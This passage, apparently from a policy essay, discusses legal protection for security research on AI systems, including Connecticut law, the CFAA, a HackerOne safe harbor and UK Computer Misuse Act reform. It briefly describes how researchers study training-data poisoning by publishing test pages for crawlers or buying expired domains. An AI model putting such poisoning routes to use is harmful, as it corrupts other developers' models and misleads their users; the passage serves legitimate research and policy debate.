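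Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, or access beyond what the owner allowed, that impairs data or a system. disclose.io recommends this wording because it excludes authorised tests. It would probably also exclude someone who only publishes a page, since the crawler, not the publisher, initiates the access.

Copyright law has an exemption for good-faith security research, but it doesn't protect anyone from liability under the CFAA. The Copyright Office was accepting comments until 28 September on whether to renew the exemption. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, some common ways of testing AI systems may not break the ban on circumventing access controls, but AI research still lacks a clear safe harbour.

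Companies can themselves authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes a framework for doing so. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, launched it on 20 January. The framework suits a researcher who tests one company's chatbot, but that company can't give permission on behalf of other developers whose crawlers might collect a test page.

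The British government promised in May 2026 to reform the Computer Misuse Act. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* calls for a workable defence that covers research into vulnerabilities and threats. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports a much narrower plan. It would cover only British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold, and only when they scan internet-facing systems. They would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without checking whether it was real. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal and had to balance research with national security.

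Publishing a test page isn't scanning, so this defence would not protect a researcher who studied poisoning. A draft law in Latvia makes protection depend partly on what happens to the system, but *Policy Pulse* (2026) argues that it should depend on the researcher's conduct and intent instead. That criticism is especially strong for poisoning, because people who publish a page can't control which crawlers collect it.

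A workable safe harbour could require researchers to use harmless text, record every test page, tell affected developers what they found, and avoid public pages whenever a private copy would be enough. Leading researchers already work similarly. Graf and colleagues put their test comments into archived copies of pages, and Carlini and colleagues returned only error messages from the expired domains they bought.
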